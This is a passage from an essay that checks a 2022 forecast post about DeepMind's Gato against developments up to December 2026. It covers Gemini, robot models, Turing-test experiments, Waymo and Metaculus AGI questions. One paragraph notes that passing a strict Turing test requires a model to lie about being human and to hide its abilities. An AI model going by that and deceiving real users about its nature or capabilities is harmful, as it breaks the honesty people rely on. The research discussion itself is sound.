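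This avoided the problem the 95% forecast had pointed to, because people had already written an enormous amount of text and code, and nobody had to train hundreds of specialists to produce it. Developers could then use reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result, like code that must pass tests. Longer context windows also made it practical to explain a new task in the prompt, which DeepMind had hoped to do with Gato but couldn't.

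In the podcast, Fridman suggested that the ability to generalise across tasks might "map right back to language". Hassabis agreed that language is people's main tool for generalising but didn't think it was the only thing that mattered. The second forecaster in the Gato II thread came closer on the details. This person expected that in two years a Gato-like model would operate a computer through text commands, use a debugger, search the internet and act as a research assistant, while robots that must react in real time would remain difficult. The list describes LLM agents well, although the forecaster expected these abilities to come from models like Gato.

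The safety researcher's forecast that separate networks would use each other as tools is half right. LLM agents rely on tools, but most of these are ordinary programs, and a single network does the writing, coding and planning that might have been split among several. The forecast fits robots better. In Gemini Robotics 2, as Parada describes it, one model talks to people, plans the steps and checks progress, and it calls a separate vision-language-action model to move the body. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) lists "tool orchestration" among the planning model's main improvements. Still, the two networks divide the work into thinking and moving, and neither specializes in a single task as each of the agents Gato copied did.

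### Is Gemini the scaled-up Gato?

Before Google released the first Gemini model in December 2023, a commenter in the Gato II thread wrote, with "a high level of confidence", that Gemini would be the scaled-up Gato. The comparison has some merit. Gemini is a very large transformer from the same company, takes in text, images, audio and video as one sequence, and handles a huge range of tasks with a single set of weights. The person who had forecast a trillion parameters later looked back and was surprised at how many of the predictions still seemed right.

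Gemini's training was quite different, however. DeepMind called Gato a "multi-modal, multi-task, multi-embodiment generalist policy", and Gemini lacks the multi-embodiment part. Gato spent most of its training learning to choose actions. The first Gemini learned from text, code, images, sound and video. It produced text and images, and had no built-in way to turn a robot's joints. Unlike Gato, it was not mostly distilled from specialists.

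Google DeepMind had to add robot actions later, in a separate line of models. The general models do contribute directly to robotics. *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence* (Graesser and Xia, 2025) shows developers how to use the models' coding ability and understanding of camera images to build robot applications. Gemini Robotics, which accepts language and images and produces movements for several kinds of robot body, has the best claim to be Gato's successor. But its designers started with a model like Gemini and added control, whereas a scaled-up Gato would have started with control and added more of everything.

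## How the post's forecasts stand in December 2026

Udell gave no year or probability for AGI, so nobody can score the claim that timelines had become "extraordinarily short". But the post also lists what AI should be able to do after another decade of progress, a list Udell described as "spitballing". Only one item has an explicit deadline, 2032. It seems fair to hold the others to roughly the same date, so a little under half of the time has passed. Udell also assumed that regulators would not ban AI from physical products before anyone could deploy it, and so far they haven't.

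| Forecast | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| "Fully competent self-driving" | On course |
| Chatbots pass an average-case Turing test | Met in text |
| Chatbots "solve" customer service | On course |
| No AI passes an adversarial Turing test by 2032 | Holds so far, but forecasters lean against it |
| Robots good enough for households and fast-food restaurants | Not yet |
| Serious use of computers without keyboard and mouse, and richer websites | Too vague to judge |
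| A scaled-up Gato can't run a humanoid robot on arbitrary unfamiliar tasks | Untestable, since nobody built one |
| The odd gaps in language models' competence narrow and often close | Apparently on course |

### Chatbots that pass for people

In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with hidden partners and tries to tell machine from human. Udell expected AI to pass the "average-case" version but not the "adversarial" one, and didn't define either. The usual distinction, according to the technology news site The Decoder, is that the judge in an adversarial test asks specific questions to expose the machine, whereas the judge in the classical test only has to believe that the machine is human. The difference is one of degree, because judges in the ordinary experiments also try to catch the machine but are not very good at it.

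The best-known experiment is by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California, San Diego, who first released their results in 2025. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, which PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* describes as the standard three-party test. After five minutes, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when a prompt told it what sort of person to play, but only 36% of the time without that prompt. Jones says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that it is "relatively easy" to write a prompt that works.

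Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finland because there is less Finnish text to learn from and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the formal written language. In May 2026 they had 36 judges each question another participant and ChatGPT 5.2, which had written its own role instructions from a description of the experiment. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. In the final assessments, 17 judges correctly identified the human, 16 mistook the machine for the human, and 3 were too unsure to count either way.

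Segersven and Henttonen counted this as a pass because the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. With so few judges, that standard is fairly easy to meet, and the results are also compatible with judges having a real advantage, being right up to about twice as often as they were wrong. Segersven and Henttonen also mention a 2025 experiment by other researchers that got a different result from Jones and Bergen's. Still, the Finnish judges had far more than five minutes and the extra time didn't visibly help them, so the average-case forecast looks met, about six years early.

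Machines have more trouble passing as human in speech than in text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken dialogues and found that human judges correctly told human speakers from machines about 73% of the time. Nine AI models given the same task averaged 45%, and the best reached 63%. Customers may therefore be more likely to notice that they are dealing with a machine on the telephone than in a chat window.

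Udell reasoned that a chatbot that passes the average-case test would be ready for "relatively-low-stakes conversational roles". That doesn't really follow, because sounding human is a different skill from sorting out a refund. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of customer-service chats in its first month. In 2025 Klarna began recruiting people for the work again, and its chief executive conceded that too much focus on cost had lowered the quality. Chatbots now do a great deal of customer service, but "solved" is too strong a word for it.

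#### Has anyone run a strict test?

Nobody appears to have run a test strict enough to settle the adversarial forecast. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, describes one such test, which lasts two hours, lets participants send images and audio as well as text, and instructs judges to ask interesting and difficult questions. The best-known strict test is part of a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who thinks a machine will pass by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who doesn't. Under the rules in Kurzweil (2002), *A wager on the Turing test*, three judges each interview the computer and three people, spending two hours with each.

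Only the longest of the Finnish games came near two hours, and the judges were ordinary volunteers with minimal instructions. Their mistakes give some idea of what better judges could do. Many took slang or a missing comma as a sign of a human writer, and in rounds judged on language, wrong guesses clearly outnumbered right ones. They did best when they used their knowledge of language models and their limitations, but they did this in only 24 of 178 rounds, and the advantage fell just short of statistical significance. In an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen also describe, a model got the slang and the facts right but was unconvincing about fear.

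To pass a strict test, a machine now also has to hide abilities that people lack, which Udell didn't anticipate. If a judge asks for something that no person could do in a minute, the machine has to pretend that it can't either. UC San Diego quotes Jones as calling the Turing test "a game about lying for the models". A model could therefore fail because it is too capable or too honest. Udell's forecast would then be technically correct, but his reason for it, that AI would still be too erratic, would no longer be true.

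In October 2025, forecasters on Matthew_Barnett's 2020 Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* gave an 85% chance that a machine would pass the Kurzweil–Kapor test before 2030. On Metaculus' 2022 question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?*, the median answer was May 2029, with a one-in-four chance that it would take until October 2033 or later. These forecasts imply less than a one-in-three chance that Udell was right.

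### Cracks in the floor, keyboards and websites

Udell expected the "cracks in the floor", nostalgebraist's phrase for a language model's occasional strange mistakes, to "narrow and often close up" over the decade.

Current models seem to make such mistakes much less often than GPT-3 did, though they still make some. This is only an impression, and an ordinary test score can do little to confirm it. A model that always fails the same few questions can score the same as one that fails different questions each time, but only the second would be erratic in the way that worried nostalgebraist. To tell them apart, a tester would have to ask the same easy questions many times, with small changes in the wording.

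The forecasts about interfaces are too vague to score. Udell expected people to "begin seriously using computers" through channels other than keyboard and mouse, and thought the obstacle was that software couldn't interpret messy human input. That obstacle has mostly gone. OpenAI released Whisper, a very accurate speech recogniser, four months after the post, and people can now talk to chatbots or show them things through a phone's camera. Yet most office work still involves typing, and Udell didn't specify how much talking would count as serious. He also wrote that "the internet learns semantics" and that websites would become more interesting than static text, images and video. Chatbots can build a small interactive page in response to a question, which might be what he had in mind, but many websites were already interactive in 2022.

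### Driving, kitchens and humanoids

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reported in early 2026 that it was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, with nobody in the driver's seat. It had started taking passengers on motorways a few months earlier. When a car's software can't determine how to proceed, it can request guidance from a remote worker, who doesn't steer the car.

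"Fully competent" should mean more than this. Waymo operates only in areas it has prepared for, and its cars have failed in situations that human drivers handle routinely. In December 2025 it recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. The same month, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and many of its cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic. With six years left, the forecast looks likely to come true in big cities and less certain elsewhere.

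Udell's forecast about robots is further from coming true. He wrote that factory robots would improve enough to work in "complicated domains like households and fast-food restaurants". Physical Intelligence's π0.5 tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, which is real progress towards this. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for the home, but planned to have staff steer it remotely through chores it couldn't do alone. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried it, a person was steering it the whole time. Restaurant chains have tested machines that do one job, such as running a deep fryer, but these are closer to ordinary factory automation than to what Udell described. The figures reported in November 2026 for Google DeepMind's newest robot model show its improvement over an older one, not how often it would finish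 a chore in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Udell also wrote that a Gato scaled up to match PaLM would still fail to control a humanoid robot on "arbitrary unfamiliar physical tasks". PaLM had more than 450 times as many parameters as Gato, and nobody has built a model near that size with Gato's approach, so the forecast can't be tested as written. It still holds if it is extended to existing robot models, but the word "arbitrary" makes it very safe, because a robot could be extremely useful and still fail on many arbitrary tasks.

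These two robot forecasts are also the only ones that depended on Gato. Anyone who had used GPT-3 and expected scaling to continue could have predicted better chatbots with fewer lapses, and probably better speech interfaces too. Waymo had already opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the public in 2020. Udell thought Gato had changed the outlook for robots, with AI "reaching out into the world of atoms", largely because of the 10 episodes of block stacking. Of the areas on his list, robotics has progressed most slowly.

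### What happened to the Metaculus forecast

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. The easier one, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system that can pass a text-only Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns in sentences called Winograd schemas, do well on the math section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The system must also be unified enough to do things like talk about the game while playing it. Such a system is closer to Udell's "subhuman AGI" than to AGI in the usual sense.

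Most of that spring's drop in the forecast came before Gato. The median had drifted around the 2040s for about a year, then fell to 2033 in a single week in April 2022. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22*, linked this to DALL-E 2, PaLM and Chinchilla, a DeepMind paper showing that developers could get better models from the same computing power. Alexander was puzzled that three releases had halved the expected time remaining, since the past decade had seen four or five equally exciting ones. He suspected that panic had played a part. Many Metaculus forecasters read LessWrong, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, had just published a very pessimistic post. A median can also move without anyone changing their mind, if new forecasters join with earlier dates.

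The blog post *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) recorded a median of 30 January 2032 on 21 April, three weeks before DeepMind announced Gato, and 9 January 2029 at its next reading, on 19 June. So roughly ten years of the fall came before Gato, and at most about three can be due to it.

Some of those three years probably are. On 20 May, Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022) criticised Yudkowsky for, among other things, mocking the Metaculus forecasters' slowness. People in the comments took it for granted that Gato had just moved the forecast sharply. One of the forecasters, David Johnston, explained there why he had moved from 2034 to 2026 "on the Gato news". His main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to build one system that handled both language and games, since this might never become an exciting area of research, and Gato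 was such a system. Gato was therefore much stronger evidence about this question, with its odd combination of requirements, than about how soon AI would match people in general.

The harder Metaculus question also requires passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test and a robot that can assemble a model car. Its forecast fell in 2022 too, and the cause is no clearer. In the comments on Chris_Leong (2023), *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, Gwern placed the turning point around December 2021, before any of the spring releases, and couldn't think of a cause. Another commenter replied that the data were too noisy to identify a month.

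The same thread contains a warning about reading too much into such trends. One commenter fitted a straight line to the harder question's forecasts, which were moving 5.5 years earlier each year, and found that the predicted date would match the current date in October 2025. A line fitted only to forecasts since the start of 2022 put this on 31 October 2023. Both dates passed with the question unresolved.

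The easier question's median has been steadier than its reputation suggests. It was 30 October 2027 in December 2022, moved to about mid-2025 in spring 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and was back to 17 October 2027 in late October 2025. Two copies of the site's listings from mid-2026 show 23 June 2028 and 3 September 2027, with the question still open. A good forecast should stay near the same date as that date approaches, and apart from 2023 this one more or less has. People who moved their expected dates to the late 2020s in 2022 ended up about where the forecasters are now, whether or not Gato was a good reason to move. The harder question's median has moved earlier, from June 2033 in October 2025 to November 2030 in mid-2026.

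People disagree about which requirement is delaying the easier question. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, considered three of the four met by February 2026, with only the Atari game left. He credits a different model for each, GPT-4.5 for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the pronouns and GPT-4 for the SAT, but the question requires a single system to meet all four. That is probably a technicality by now, since newer models can generally do what older ones could.

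If Mollick is right, Johnston's original doubt was better than the update that replaced it. Laboratories mostly concentrated on language, code and computer use, and didn't need their best models to learn old Atari games, although Gato had seemed to show that they would build single systems for language and games.

Udell does not appear to have publicly revisited these forecasts or predicted a date for AGI since. Later in 2022, Udell wrote an overview of shard theory, an account of how training gives an AI its values. In 2023, Udell and several other researchers showed that adding a fixed vector to GPT-2's internal activations can steer its output.
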